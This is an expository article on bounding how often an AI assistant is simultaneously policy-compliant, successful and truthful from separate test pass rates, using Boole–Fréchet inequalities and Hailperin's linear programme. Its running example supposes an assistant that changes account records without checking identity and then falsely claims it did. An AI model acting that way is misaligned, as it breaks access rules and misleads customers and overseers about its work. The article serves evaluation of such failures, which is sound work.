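# Bounding a model's combined property from overlapping test results

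## Combined properties, pass rates and what the probability refers to

Evaluators usually test an AI model for one property at a time, or two together, and publish the share of trials in which the model showed each property or pair. Someone deciding whether to use the model often cares about a combination, such as whether it finishes the job, follows the rules while doing so and then reports honestly on what it did. The published shares rarely determine exactly how often that combination occurs, but they limit it to an interval. George Boole posed the general problem in 1854, and Theodore Hailperin recast it in 1965 as a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation that finds both ends of the interval. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) apply the same method to systems built from several AI agents in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*.

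Take an assistant, a language model with access to a company's customer records, that handles account requests such as refunds and changes of address. Three yes-or-no properties matter in each conversation:

- A: the assistant follows the access policy, for instance by checking who the customer is before it opens the account.
- B: it completes the task.
- C: it reports truthfully what it did.

An assistant can have some of these properties without the others. If it changes the right address without checking who is asking, it has B but not A, and if it then tells the customer that it ran the check, it lacks C too. *PROBE* (2026), a method for auditing agents that use software tools, treats task success and policy compliance as separate criteria because an agent can leave the records exactly as the customer wanted but break a rule along the way.

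Suppose an evaluation team has run six tests on the assistant, each on 500 conversations of its own. The figures are invented.

| Test | Passes out of 500 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 0.90 |
| B | 425 | 0.85 |
| C | 400 | 0.80 |
| A and B | 400 | 0.80 |
| B and C | 360 | 0.72 |
| A and C | 375 | 0.75 |

The company wants to know how often the assistant does all three things, and how often it completes the task but breaks the policy and misreports what it did. The second outcome is probably the one the company would least like to overlook, because the customer got what they asked for and has little reason to complain.

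Both questions are realistic. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. GPT-5, one of the three models, judged each run on policy compliance, truthfulness about actions taken and several other points. GPT-5 completed 0.79 of the retail tasks, but only 0.58 when the same run also had to pass six such checks. Mistral-Large-3 fell from 0.68 to 0.16, which put it behind Kimi-K2-Thinking (0.61, falling to 0.27), although it had been ahead on task completion alone. Cao and colleagues could count the runs that passed everything because they had every verdict for every run. The team testing the account assistant has 3,000 conversations, none with a verdict on all three properties.

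### Cells and the joint distribution

An episode is one run of the model on one task drawn from a stated set of tasks. Here, each episode is one conversation about one account request. A, B and C are component properties, and a combined property is any combination of them using "and", "or" and "not", such as "A and B and C" or "B and not A and not C". In probability theory, each of these properties is an event, which either happens or does not happen in a given episode.

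"Compound property" already has another meaning in AI testing, though it would be the natural name for such a combination. *Property Testing AI* (Lintilhac, 2025), a Dartmouth doctoral thesis, places compound properties in a taxonomy alongside simple, higher-order and other properties. The testing method *TEL'M* (Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac, 2024) defines a property as simple if evaluators can score each response by itself and average the scores, and as compound if it makes sense only when they compare several responses to specially crafted prompts. Its example of a compound property is whether accuracy falls as prompts become more complex, which no single response can show. By that definition, "A and B and C" is a simple property, because evaluators can score each episode 1 or 0 and average the scores.

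With three component properties, every episode falls into exactly one of eight patterns, or cells. With n properties, there are 2^n cells. The joint distribution gives each cell's probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of any combined property is the sum of the probabilities of the cells where that property holds. The table lists the cells, the tests that count each one as a pass, and two illustrative joint distributions.

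| Cell | A | B | C | Tests that count it as a pass | Distribution I | Distribution II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | all six | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | A; B; A and B | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | A; C; A and C | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | B; C; B and C | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | yes | no | no | A | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 6 | no | yes | no | B | 0.01 | 0.04 |
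| 7 | no | no | yes | C | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 8 | no | no | no | none | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Each pass rate is a sum of cells:

- A: cells 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 = 0.90
- B: cells 1 + 2 + 4 + 6 = 0.85
- C: cells 1 + 3 + 4 + 7 = 0.80
- A and B: cells 1 + 2 = 0.80
- B and C: cells 1 + 4 = 0.72
- A and C: cells 1 + 3 = 0.75

The company's two questions concern cell 1, where the assistant does everything right, and cell 6, the bad cell. Both distributions reproduce all six pass rates exactly, but they give different answers to both questions. The assistant does everything right in 68 per cent of episodes under distribution I and 71 per cent under distribution II, and it lands in the bad cell in 1 per cent and 4 per cent respectively. The six pass rates don't determine which distribution is correct because there are eight unknown cells and only seven equations (six pass rates, plus the requirement that the cells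 add up to 1), so one number remains free.

The usual way to set that free number is to assume independence. Two events are independent if the probability that both happen equals the product of their separate probabilities, so learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. The assistant's properties aren't independent even in pairs. For A and B the product is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, but the pair test gave 0.80. For B and C the product is 0.68 and the measured rate is 0.72, and for A and C they are 0.72 and 0.75. In each pair, successes occur together somewhat more often than they would under independence, and so do failures. Multiplying all three separate rates gives the independence product, 0.612, but the pair tests contradict the assumption behind it.

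Even if each pair's joint rate equaled the product of its individual rates, that would not establish independence among all three. For example, two fair coin tosses give three events: the first coin shows heads, the second shows heads, and the two coins agree. Any two occur together with probability 1/4, as independence requires. But all three also occur together with probability 1/4, whereas independence would require 1/8. Showing that three events are independent therefore also requires the probability of all three together, which nobody has measured here.

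### What the probability ranges over

The six pass rates can go into one calculation only if they are shares of the same thing, which in this example is the episodes of one fixed model. An episode is one run of the assistant on an account request drawn at random from the stated set. The probability of a cell is the long-run share of episodes that show that cell's combination of properties. Cybenko and colleagues also hold the model fixed and use a probability distribution over the inputs it will receive in its intended use. Many models give different responses to the same prompt, so chance can affect the response as well as the choice of input.

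"One fixed model" here requires more than a fixed base model. According to *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026), an agent's score belongs to a whole configuration: the base model, the software around it, its tools, its prompts, the rule for when it stops, the checker and the budget. If the account assistant gets a new search tool, the six rates strictly describe the configuration without that tool.

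The set of tasks also needs to be stated carefully, because the method requires all six samples to come from one common set of account requests. Some evaluators treat their test set as the entire population of interest. *IBIB* (2026), for example, reports a system's score as a census of a locked bank of tasks and makes no claim about business tasks outside it. That is reasonable for a single score, but it would make the present calculation invalid. If each test's 500 episodes were a separate population, the six rates would describe six different populations and would have no common joint distribution.

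The probability could range over two other things. One is models drawn from a class, such as all assistants that a supplier might deliver. Each cell then holds a share of models, and 0.90 for A means that nine models in ten have the property. The arithmetic stays the same, but each property now needs a threshold, because a model that follows the policy in most episodes neither has nor lacks A until somebody sets one. Cybenko and colleagues do this for correctness when they count a model as having the property if it answers, say, at least 95 per cent of random prompts correctly. With that threshold for both A and B, a model could have both properties but show them together in only 90 per cent of its episodes, if it misses each in a different 5 per cent. The result would also describe the class, and it would apply to the assistant on the company's servers only as far as that assistant counts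 as a random draw. Scores need not depend on a class; the ability scores in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), for example, are explicitly not relative to a population of test-takers.

The other possibility is that each probability is an observer's degree of belief. The six numbers then need not come from counts, and 0.90 is how confident the observer is that the assistant will follow the policy in the next conversation. The interval for "A and B and C" becomes a consistency condition, because an observer who holds the six beliefs contradicts themselves if they give the combination a probability outside the interval. Sampling error does not directly apply. Test results affect these beliefs through whatever rule the observer uses to learn from them, and two observers with the same results may start from different numbers.

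Notation makes it easy to mistake a share of episodes for a belief about the model. Cybenko and colleagues write a confidence statement as the probability that a model belongs to the set of models whose accuracy lies within a certain range, even though the model is fixed and only the test sample varies. They take 95 per cent confidence to mean that 95 per cent of similar test sets would lead to a similar estimate.

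### Why the joint result is missing

If the evaluators had scored A, B and C in the same 500 episodes, they would only have needed to count cells 1 and 6. Evaluators often don't have such data.

Different teams write and run their own tests. For example, a security group writes conversations that probe the access policy, and a product group writes others that measure task completion. Every benchmark run produces a verdict for each item, but evaluators routinely discard these verdicts once they have computed the total, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). That paper's archive of more than 10.7 million individual responses from 444 models shows that the data can be kept. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that most benchmarks release only aggregate scores, and it depended on two projects that release a result for every agent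 on every task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used average scores because item-level results were unavailable for many of the benchmarks it covered.

Publishing the verdicts helps with the combined property only if the teams used the same episodes. Five hundred verdicts on A and five hundred on B from different episodes contain no information about how A and B are correlated.

Some properties are also hard to score in the same run. To test truthful reporting, an evaluator might stage a failed database call and see whether the assistant reports it, but the assistant then has no chance to complete the task in that episode. A *PROBE*-style audit uses a trained prober that adapts the conversation to search for policy violations. An evaluator could record task completion in the same conversations, but that would give the completion rate under pressure, and the company wants the rate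 with ordinary customers. The combined property still has a definite frequency in ordinary episodes, because the assistant either does all three things or does not, but no test measures that frequency directly.

### Shared properties and shared episodes

Two tests can overlap by sharing a property or by sharing conversations. Here, "overlapping tests" always means tests that share at least one component property. The test of "A and B" and the test of "B and C" share B, although the team ran them on a thousand separate conversations. Sharing B is enough for their pass rates to constrain each other and the rate at which A, B and C occur together. B appears in 85 per cent of episodes, A and B together in 80 per cent, and B and C together in 72 per cent. Because 80 and 72 add up to more than 85, some episodes must show all three properties.

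Tests share episodes when the evaluators record several verdicts on the same runs. They can then count the joint frequencies directly, so no bound is needed. A pair test does this for two properties. Someone judges A and B in the same conversation, but the results record only whether the assistant showed both.

Results from separate tests are easily mistaken for paired results. Suppose an analyst puts the 500 verdicts from the test of A in one column of a spreadsheet and the 500 from the test of B in the next. Row 17 now looks like one episode with two verdicts, but it joins two unrelated conversations, so the share of rows with two passes is meaningless. Bhardwaj and colleagues, whose components are agents in a pipeline rather than properties of one model, guard against this by using a directly counted joint rate only when the user explicitly asserts that the whole pipeline ran on the same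 tasks. Otherwise, they use bounds. The user's assertion cannot be checked from the table of passes and failures. A user who forgets to make it gets a result that is looser than necessary but still valid, while a false assertion produces an unsound guarantee.

For now, the account assistant example makes three simplifying assumptions. The first is that the six pass rates are exact, although 450 passes in 500 episodes fix a rate only to within a few percentage points. The second is that the tests never misjudge an episode. The third is that all six tests drew on the same set of account requests, under the same conditions, with the same version of the assistant. The third assumption can fail badly even for a single property. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) records that one model, LLaMA 65B, scored 63.7 on a well-known knowledge test under one evaluation program and 48.8 under another. With discrepancies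 that large among the six rates, the equations for the eight cells might have no solution.

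## Bounds from separate pass rates, from Boole in 1854 to Fréchet

Suppose the team had run only the first three tests, so that the company knew the pass rates for A, B and C (0.90, 0.85 and 0.80) but nothing about the pairs. George Boole, the English mathematician who turned "and", "or" and "not" into an algebra, studied questions of this kind in *The Laws of Thought* (1854). His general problem was to take the probabilities of some events, simple or combined, and find what follows for any other event connected with them.

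Boole wanted to allow combinations among the data because real records often include them. In one of his examples, a survey of a district gives the share of houses with fever, the share with cholera, and the share that had neither disease and were clean. The problem is to find the share of insanitary houses.

### What Boole's algebra achieved

Boole's method gives each event of known probability its own letter, even if the event is a combination of other events. Logical algebra then sorts every pattern of these events into four groups: those where the target event must happen, those where it cannot happen, those where it may or may not happen, and those that are impossible. The probability of the target is the total probability of the first group plus an unknown fraction, c, of the total probability of the third. Setting c to 0 and then to 1 gives the lower and upper limits.

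Boole's simplest illustration uses thunder and hail, but the same reasoning applies to the account assistant. The pass rates of 0.90 for A and 0.80 for "A and B" are enough to bound the rate for B. The assistant has B in the 0.80 of episodes where it shows both properties and lacks B in the 0.10 where it shows only A. In the remaining 0.10, where it lacks A, these two rates don't determine whether it has B. The probability of B is therefore 0.80 + 0.10c, where Boole's algebra identifies c as the share of policy-breaking episodes in which the assistant still completes the task. Since c is between 0 and 1, the probability of B is between 0.80 and 0.90. The separate test of B gave 0.85, so c is one half.

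Boole's method goes wrong when it assigns probabilities to the patterns, because it treats the known events as independent except where the data reveal a connection. This does no harm in the thunder example, because the data fix the totals anyway. But with only the separate rates for A, B and C, every pattern is possible and each one determines whether "A and B and C" holds, so no c appears. The method then returns the independence product, 0.612, with no interval, even though distributions I and II have the same separate rates and both give higher figures.

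Arthur Cayley criticised Boole's handling of independent causes in October 1853, and Henry Wilbraham attacked Boole's book as soon as it came out, arguing that Boole had made unnecessary assumptions. A bookseller's note on the antiquarian site ABAA, which recounts the dispute, calls Wilbraham's argument convincing. But the publicity for *The Last Challenge Problem*, a book about Boole's theory listed by the seller BooksRun, maintains that the theory is not wrong and needs only a few simple repairs.

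Part of the disagreement is probably about what a probability is. Boole held that it always depends on what someone knows, and he defended assuming independence when no connection is known. That is at least arguable for an observer's degrees of belief. But the company wants to know a long-run share of episodes, and A and B may be dependent even if the company knows of no connection between them.

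Boole also had a method that avoids the assumption. In a chapter on what he called statistical conditions, he worked out the largest and smallest possible size of a class from the sizes of other classes, then applied the results to probabilities. He credited the two-class case to Augustus De Morgan, whose example was that if most men in a company have coats and most have waistcoats, some must have both.

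Boole admitted that his rules did not always give the narrowest limits. He sketched a method for finding them, which considers weighted sums of the known probabilities that can never exceed the target and chooses the weights that make the sum as large as possible. He believed he had proved the method sufficient in a manuscript written about four years earlier, but he had lost the manuscript. The method is recognisably a linear programme of the kind Hailperin later used.

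### The bounds for "and" and "or"

A general method is unnecessary when the data are separate pass rates and the combined property is a plain "and" or "or". Let p₁ to pₙ be the pass rates of n properties.

The upper bound for "and" is the smallest of the n rates, because every episode with all n properties has the rarest one.

For the lower bound, count failures. An episode that misses the combination lacks at least one property, so the share of such episodes is at most the sum of the separate failure rates, (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ). The rest must have all n properties. Their share is therefore at least

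1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)] = p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1).

A probability can't be negative, so the lower bound is this figure or 0, whichever is larger. The assistant's failure rates are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, which add up to 0.45. It does all three things in at least 55 and at most 80 per cent of episodes.

For "or", the lower bound is the largest rate, since every episode with the most common property counts. The upper bound is the sum of the rates, capped at 1, because adding the rates counts every qualifying episode at least once. Applying these bounds to the assistant's failure rates puts the probability that it gets at least one thing wrong between 0.20 and 0.45. Subtracting both numbers from 1 gives the interval for getting everything right, 0.55 to 0.80.

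The upper bound for "or" is called Boole's inequality, or the union bound. Statisticians who use it to control errors across several tests usually call the procedure the Bonferroni adjustment. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Carlo Emilio Bonferroni himself credited the inequality to Boole in 1936.

"Not" needs no extra rule. A property with pass rate p is absent with probability 1 − p, and that figure goes into the same formulas:

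- B without C combines 0.85 with 0.20. The lower bound is 0.85 + 0.20 − 1 = 0.05 and the upper bound is 0.20.
- B without A and without C, the bad cell, combines 0.85, 0.10 and 0.20. The sum minus 2 is negative, so the lower bound is 0. The upper bound is 0.10.

The company can conclude from the second interval that the assistant completes the task while breaking the policy and misreporting in at most one episode in ten, however the failures overlap, because it breaks the policy no more often than that. But the three rates don't guarantee a lower rate.

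### Why both ends are possible

A correct interval may still be wider than necessary. To show that it is sharp, one has to produce, for each endpoint, a joint distribution that has the given pass rates and reaches that endpoint. Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026), in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, credit Boole with the inequalities for "or" and the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet with showing that they are the best possible. They are therefore called the Boole–Fréchet inequalities, a name that also covers the bounds for "and".

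Both constructions can be illustrated with 1,000 episodes in a row. The upper end occurs when the successes are nested. If the assistant shows C in the first 800 episodes, B in the first 850 and A in the first 900, all three occur together in the first 800. The lower end occurs when the failures don't overlap. If A fails in episodes 1 to 100, B in 101 to 250 and C in 251 to 450, all three occur together only in the remaining 550.

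| Cell | What the assistant does | Successes nested | Failures kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 2 | A and B, not C | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 3 | A and C, not B | 0 | 0.15 |
| 4 | B and C, not A | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | A only | 0.05 | 0 |
| 6 | B only | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | C only | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | none of the three | 0.10 | 0 |

Both columns reproduce the three separate rates. The same constructions work for any number of properties. If the failure rates add up to more than 1, the failures laid end to end wrap around to the start of the row. Every episode then has at least one failure, so the combination never occurs. No property's failures overlap themselves, because each failure rate is at most 1. Swapping successes and failures gives the matching proof for "or".

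Every value between 0.55 and 0.80 is also possible. If half the episodes follow one column and half the other, the separate rates stay the same and the rate for "A and B and C" is 0.675. Other proportions give the other values. The three rates alone therefore can't narrow the interval, but further information, such as the pair rates, can. For example, the nested column would require a rate of 0.85 for "A and B", but the measured rate was 0.80.

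The lower end depends on all the pass rates, but the upper end depends only on the lowest one. Raising A from 0.90 to 0.95 lifts the lower end from 0.55 to 0.60 but leaves the upper end at 0.80, because C still has the lowest pass rate. Raising C from 0.80 to 0.85 lifts both ends by 0.05.

### When the lower bound is 0

The lower bound for "and" is 0 when the failure rates of the n properties add up to 1 or more, or equivalently, when their average pass rate is at most 1 − 1/n. For example, if four properties each have a pass rate of 0.75, their failure rates add up to exactly 1, and the interval is [0, 0.75].

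It is easy to imagine an assistant that reaches that lower bound of 0. Suppose that customers make four kinds of request in equal numbers: refunds, address changes, password resets and account closures. If each kind always makes the assistant fail on a different one of the four properties, it passes each test three times in four but fails at least one test in every conversation. The four pass rates are consistent with this case, but they don't make it likely.

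Long lists of properties have the same problem even when each pass rate is high, because each new property lowers the bound by its own failure rate until it reaches zero. The last column of the table is for the case where every property has a pass rate of 0.95.

| Number of properties | Average rate at or below which the lower bound is 0 | Lower bound with every rate at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
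| 3 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0 |

If each property has a pass rate of 0.95, the upper bound stays at 0.95 however many properties are combined, but the lower bound falls to 0.50 with ten properties and to 0 with twenty. To guarantee from separate rates alone that ten properties hold together in at least 90 per cent of episodes, an evaluator needs those rates to average at least 0.99.

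### "At least two of three" and other combinations

Some combinations are neither a plain "and" nor a plain "or". For example, the company might tolerate one lapse per conversation and ask how often the assistant shows at least two of the three properties. Boole's rules give a lower bound for each pair, and the highest is for A and B, which occur together in at least 0.90 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.75 of episodes. The assistant therefore shows at least two properties in at least 0.75 of episodes, though this bound isn't sharp.

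Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, gives sharp formulas for "at least k of n" and "at most k of n", and derives bounds for "exactly k of n" from them. His proofs build the extreme distributions directly. He pictures the episodes as a line of length 1 and each event as a layer covering part of it. The height of the stack at any point is the number of events occurring there. To make "at least k" as common as possible, he rearranges the layers without changing their lengths. Layers beyond the kth in a stack are surplus and could be used to bring a shorter stack up to k, so he splits stacks taller than k when part of the line is empty. He also moves layers out of stacks that are too short to count.

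For the assistant, this is easier to apply to failures. The assistant shows at least two properties unless at least two fail. The failure rates add up to 0.45, and each episode with at least two failures counts at least twice toward that sum, so such episodes make up at most 0.45 / 2 = 0.225 of all episodes. The assistant therefore shows at least two properties in at least 0.775 of episodes, slightly above Boole's 0.75. The upper bound is 1, since the failures may never coincide.

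Halving the sum of the failure rates can give too high a bound. If C's pass rate were 0.60, the failure rates would be 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40, and half their sum would be 0.325. But every double failure must include a failure of A or B, and those failures cover at most 0.25 of the episodes. C fails so often that it would take part in every double failure. Salako's formula sets such dominant events aside before dividing, and his paper gives a quick test for how many there are.

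For combinations in general he uses dynamic programming, which breaks one large choice into a sequence of smaller ones. The state at each step consists of the length of line still to fill, the amount of each layer still to place, and the stacks built so far. Each step fills one slice of the line and adds to the total the length of the slice where the target event occurs. The best choice maximises that length plus the most that can be added using the remaining line and layers.

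Here is the calculation for double failures, starting with a line of length 1 and failures of 0.10 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.20 for C:

1. Fill a slice of length 0.20 with all of C's failures. Pair 0.075 of them with failures of A and 0.125 with failures of B. The whole slice counts, so the gain is 0.20. Failures of 0.025 remain for A and 0.025 for B.
2. Fill a slice of length 0.025 with those remaining failures, together. The gain is 0.025.
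3. Fill the last 0.775 with episodes that have no failures. The gain is 0.

The total is 0.225, as before. A different first slice can give a lower total. If C's failures were paired with all 0.10 of A's and 0.10 of B's, the first gain would still be 0.20, but B's last 0.05 would be left unpaired and the total would stay at 0.20. Salako proves that some sequence of at most n + 1 steps always reaches the sharp bound.

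He also finds the largest probability that all the events in one group, whichever it is, occur and none in the other groups do, which is useful for studying conflicts between groups of properties. If B is in one group and A and C are in the other, two kinds of episode count. In the first, the assistant completes the task but breaks the policy and misreports. In the second, it keeps to the policy and reports truthfully but doesn't complete the task. The first kind can make up at most 0.10 of the episodes and the second at most 0.15. Both can reach their limits at once, so the maximum is 0.25.

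The dynamic programme is mainly useful for understanding the bounds. Salako says that for an arbitrary combination the calculation is still a linear programme with 2ⁿ unknowns, and that it takes less computation only in special cases such as "at least k of n". The framework can also include rates for pairs or other combinations, each as one more linear constraint on the cells.

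## Hailperin's linear programme of 1965

The company also has results from the three pair tests, which the Boole–Fréchet formulas cannot use. The American logician Theodore Hailperin dealt with such mixed data in his 1965 paper *Best Possible Inequalities for the Probability of a Logical Function of Events*. He treated the probability of each cell as an unknown, so that each pass rate becomes an equation. The interval runs from the smallest to the largest total probability that the cells of the combined property can have while all the equations hold.

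This is a linear programme, a problem of minimising or maximising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities.

### The general form

Let xⱼ be the probability of cell j, and let pᵢ be the pass rate from test i, which may concern any combination of the properties. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if that combination holds in cell j and 0 if it doesn't. Let cⱼ be 1 if the combined property of interest holds in cell j and 0 if it doesn't. With Σⱼ standing for a sum over all the cells, the programme is to minimise, and then maximise,

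Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ

under these conditions:

- Σⱼ xⱼ = 1
- Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ = pᵢ for every test i
- xⱼ ≥ 0 for every cell j

Hailperin allowed any logical combination in both the data and the target, as Kaski and colleagues point out. Asking a new question about the same tests changes only the cⱼ.

Boros, in *Polynomially computable sharp probability bounds*, asks how probable it is that at most one of three events, X, Y and Z, occurs. None of the given probabilities is for a single event or for two events occurring together. Exactly two of the three events occur with probability 1/3, X and Y agree (both occur or neither does) with probability 1/2, and "(X and Y) or Z" has probability 5/6.

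"X and Y, or Z" is true whenever exactly two events occur, so the other two cells where it is true, "Z alone" and "all three", have a total probability of 5/6 − 1/3 = 1/2. X and Y agree in both of those cells, and the data allow a probability of only 1/2 for agreement, so the cell with no events must have probability 0. "X alone" and "Y alone" have a total probability of 1/6, because "X and Y, or Z" is false in both. "Z alone" can have any probability from 0 to 1/2. The answer is the interval from 1/6 to 2/3.

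Hansen, Jaumard and colleagues (1999) credit the programme to Hailperin in *Probabilistic Satisfiability with Imprecise Probabilities*. They list several researchers who also obtained it, including Nilsson, who worked on probabilistic logic in artificial intelligence. They call the whole family of problems "probabilistic satisfiability".

### The account assistant by hand

Let t, the one number that the six tests leave free, be the probability of cell 1. The other cells follow by subtraction. Cells 1 and 2 make up the 0.80 for "A and B", so cell 2 is 0.80 − t. Cell 6 is what remains of B after removing cells 1, 2 and 4:

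0.85 − t − (0.80 − t) − (0.72 − t) = t − 0.67

| Cell | What the assistant does | Probability | Not negative if | At t = 0.67 | At t = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | t | t ≥ 0 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 2 | A and B, not C | 0.80 − t | t ≤ 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 3 | A and C, not B | 0.75 − t | t ≤ 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 4 | B and C, not A | 0.72 − t | t ≤ 0.72 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 5 | A only | t − 0.65 | t ≥ 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
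| 6 | B only | t − 0.67 | t ≥ 0.67 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 7 | C only | t − 0.67 | t ≥ 0.67 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 8 | none of the three | 0.72 − t | t ≤ 0.72 | 0.05 | 0 |

All eight conditions hold together only if t is between 0.67 and 0.72. The separate rates alone gave a range of 0.55 to 0.80, so the pair tests cut the width of the interval from 0.25 to 0.05.

The independence product, 0.612, is below the interval. If t were 0.612, cells 6 and 7 would each have a probability of −0.058, so no assistant with these six pass rates can do everything right as rarely as 61.2% of the time.

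Every other combined property also depends only on t:

| Combined property | In terms of t | Interval | From separate rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B and C | t | [0.67, 0.72] | [0.55, 0.80] |
| B without A and without C | t − 0.67 | [0, 0.05] | [0, 0.10] |
| B without C | 0.13 | exactly 0.13 | [0.05, 0.20] |
| At least two of the three | 2.27 − 2t | [0.83, 0.93] | [0.775, 1] |
| None of the three | 0.72 − t | [0, 0.05] | [0, 0.10] |

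The rate for B without C is exact because adding cells 2 and 6 cancels t. It equals the rate for B minus the rate for "B and C".

A single t determines every row, so the company can't choose the favourable end of every interval at once. If the assistant does everything right in 72 per cent of episodes, it also lands in the bad cell in 5 per cent, the worst possible figure. In 100 typical conversations, the assistant completes the task in 85, but 5 of those 85 lack A and 13 lack C. If the 5 are all among the 13, then 72 of the completed conversations are flawless and 5 have both faults. If the 5 and the 13 don't overlap, only 67 are flawless, but none has both faults.

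This hand calculation is a small example of Fourier's elimination, which removes unknowns from a system of inequalities one at a time. Veneziani (2008) reports in *Graph-based upper bounds for the probability of the union of events* that Hailperin showed Boole's own method is equivalent to Fourier's.

Veneziani writes out the programme for three events that each have probability 0.5, with probability 0.25 for every pair. The example of two coin tosses and their agreement has the same rates. The table's method puts the probability of all three events between 0 and 0.25, and the probability of at least one between 0.75 and 1. Veneziani's printed solution for the upper bound of 1 is the coin example, with probability 0.25 that all three events occur and 0.25 that each occurs without the other two.

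With four properties there are 16 cells, and fixing all the separate and pair rates still leaves five numbers free. Finding the bounds by hand is tedious, so one uses software, although the amount of computation can rise steeply as properties are added.

### Why the interval is sharp

A value of t outside [0.67, 0.72] makes some cell negative, so the interval is correct. It also can't be narrower, because moving either end inward would exclude an assistant that fits every test result. The last two columns of the cell table describe the assistants at the two ends. Each column has no negative numbers, adds up to 1, and reproduces all six pass rates. For example, 100 conversations would give the lower case if 67 were in cell 1, 13 in cell 2, 8 in cell 3, 5 in cell 4, 2 in cell 5 and 5 in cell 8.

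Mixing the two columns in different proportions gives every value between 0.67 and 0.72, as it did for the separate rates. Distribution I takes 20 per cent of its episodes from the column for 0.72 and the rest from the column for 0.67, while distribution II takes 80 per cent from the column for 0.72.

The same argument works for any number of properties. If at least one joint distribution satisfies the equations, the set of all such distributions is closed and bounded, so the target has a smallest and a largest value on that set. Mixing the distributions that give these two values produces every value in between. Boros credits Hailperin with showing that the bounds are sharp and notes that each optimal solution gives an example that attains its bound.

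A sharp interval can still be wide. In a numerical example with six events, Veneziani compares three upper bounds on the probability that at least one occurs, all calculated from the separate and pair rates. Two older formulas give 1 and 0.891. Veneziani's gives 0.813, the lowest upper bound the programme can give with these data, while the true probability is 0.674.

### A short proof for each end

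Nobody has to solve the programme again to check its answer. The lower end follows from one inequality:

P(A and B and C) ≥ P(A and B) + P(B and C) − P(B) = 0.80 + 0.72 − 0.85 = 0.67

We can verify it by counting how often each cell appears on the right-hand side. Cell 1 belongs to both pairs and to B, so it appears 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 time. Cells 2 and 4 each belong to one pair and to B, so each appears 1 − 1 = 0 times. Cell 6 belongs only to B, so it appears −1 times. The other cells don't appear. The right-hand side is therefore cell 1 minus cell 6, which can't be larger than cell 1. The upper end is 0.72, the rate at which B and C occur together, because all three properties can't occur together more often than that.

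Such inequalities are called dual certificates, because finding the best one is a linear programme in its own right, the dual of the original. For a lower bound it works as follows:

1. Give every pass rate a weight, which may be positive, negative or zero, and give one more weight to the total probability of 1.
2. In each cell, add the weights of the tests that count the cell as a pass, plus the weight of the total.
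3. Require the result to be at most 1 in cells where the combined property holds and at most 0 in all others.
4. Among the weights that meet this requirement, choose those that make the weighted sum of the pass rates, plus the weight of the total, as large as possible.

For an upper bound, "at most" becomes "at least" and the weights are chosen to make the sum as small as possible. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the best weights give exactly the bound that the original programme finds. Boole's method of weighted sums is in effect this dual programme, so the theorem shows that his method is sufficient to find these bounds.

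Weights that meet the requirement give a valid bound even if they aren't the best. For instance, P(A and B) + P(A and C) − P(A) also can't exceed t, but it equals only 0.65.

The check on the cells doesn't involve the pass rates, so a certificate remains valid when the rates change. Hansen and colleagues use this to turn the programme into a formula in which the lower end is the largest of a finite list of weighted sums and the upper end is the smallest of a second list. For three properties, the lists are short when all the separate and pair rates are known.

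| Lower end: the largest of | Value | Upper end: the smallest of | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | P(A and B) | 0.80 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and C) − P(A) | 0.65 | P(A and C) | 0.75 |
| P(A and B) + P(B and C) − P(B) | 0.67 | P(B and C) | 0.72 |
| P(A and C) + P(B and C) − P(C) | 0.67 | 1 − P(A) − P(B) − P(C) + P(A and B) + P(B and C) + P(A and C) | 0.72 |

If the team repeats the six tests after an update, it can put the new rates into these expressions.

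Hansen and colleagues derive similar lists for an extension of a challenge problem that Boole posed in 1851. The problem concerns two causes and an effect that never occurs without at least one of them. If the data include how often each cause occurs together with the effect, the effect's probability is at least the larger of these two joint rates and at most their sum. Other limits apply if a cause often occurs without producing the effect. The derivation doesn't assume that the causes are independent.

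### Rates that can't all be right

If the team had measured B and C together at 0.60 instead of 0.72, the programme would have no solution. The separate rates require B and C to coincide in at least 0.85 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.65 of episodes. At 0.60, the share of episodes with neither B nor C would have to be −0.05.

Boole called the requirements for consistent data "conditions of possible experience". For two properties and their pair rate, Kaski and colleagues list them: the pair rate is not negative, it is no higher than either separate rate, and the separate rates sum to at most 1 plus the pair rate. The figure of 0.60 breaks the last condition.

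In general, these conditions come from weights that add up to 0 or less in every cell, so the same weighted sum of correct pass rates can't be positive. Here the weights are +1 for B, +1 for C, −1 for "B and C" and −1 for the total. The measured rates give 0.85 + 0.80 − 0.60 − 1 = 0.05, so they can't all be correct. A programme with no solution therefore also has a short proof that none exists. *Boole's Conditions of Possible Experience and Reasoning under Uncertainty* describes how to obtain the full list of conditions by enumerating the extreme rays, or outermost directions, of a polyhedron.

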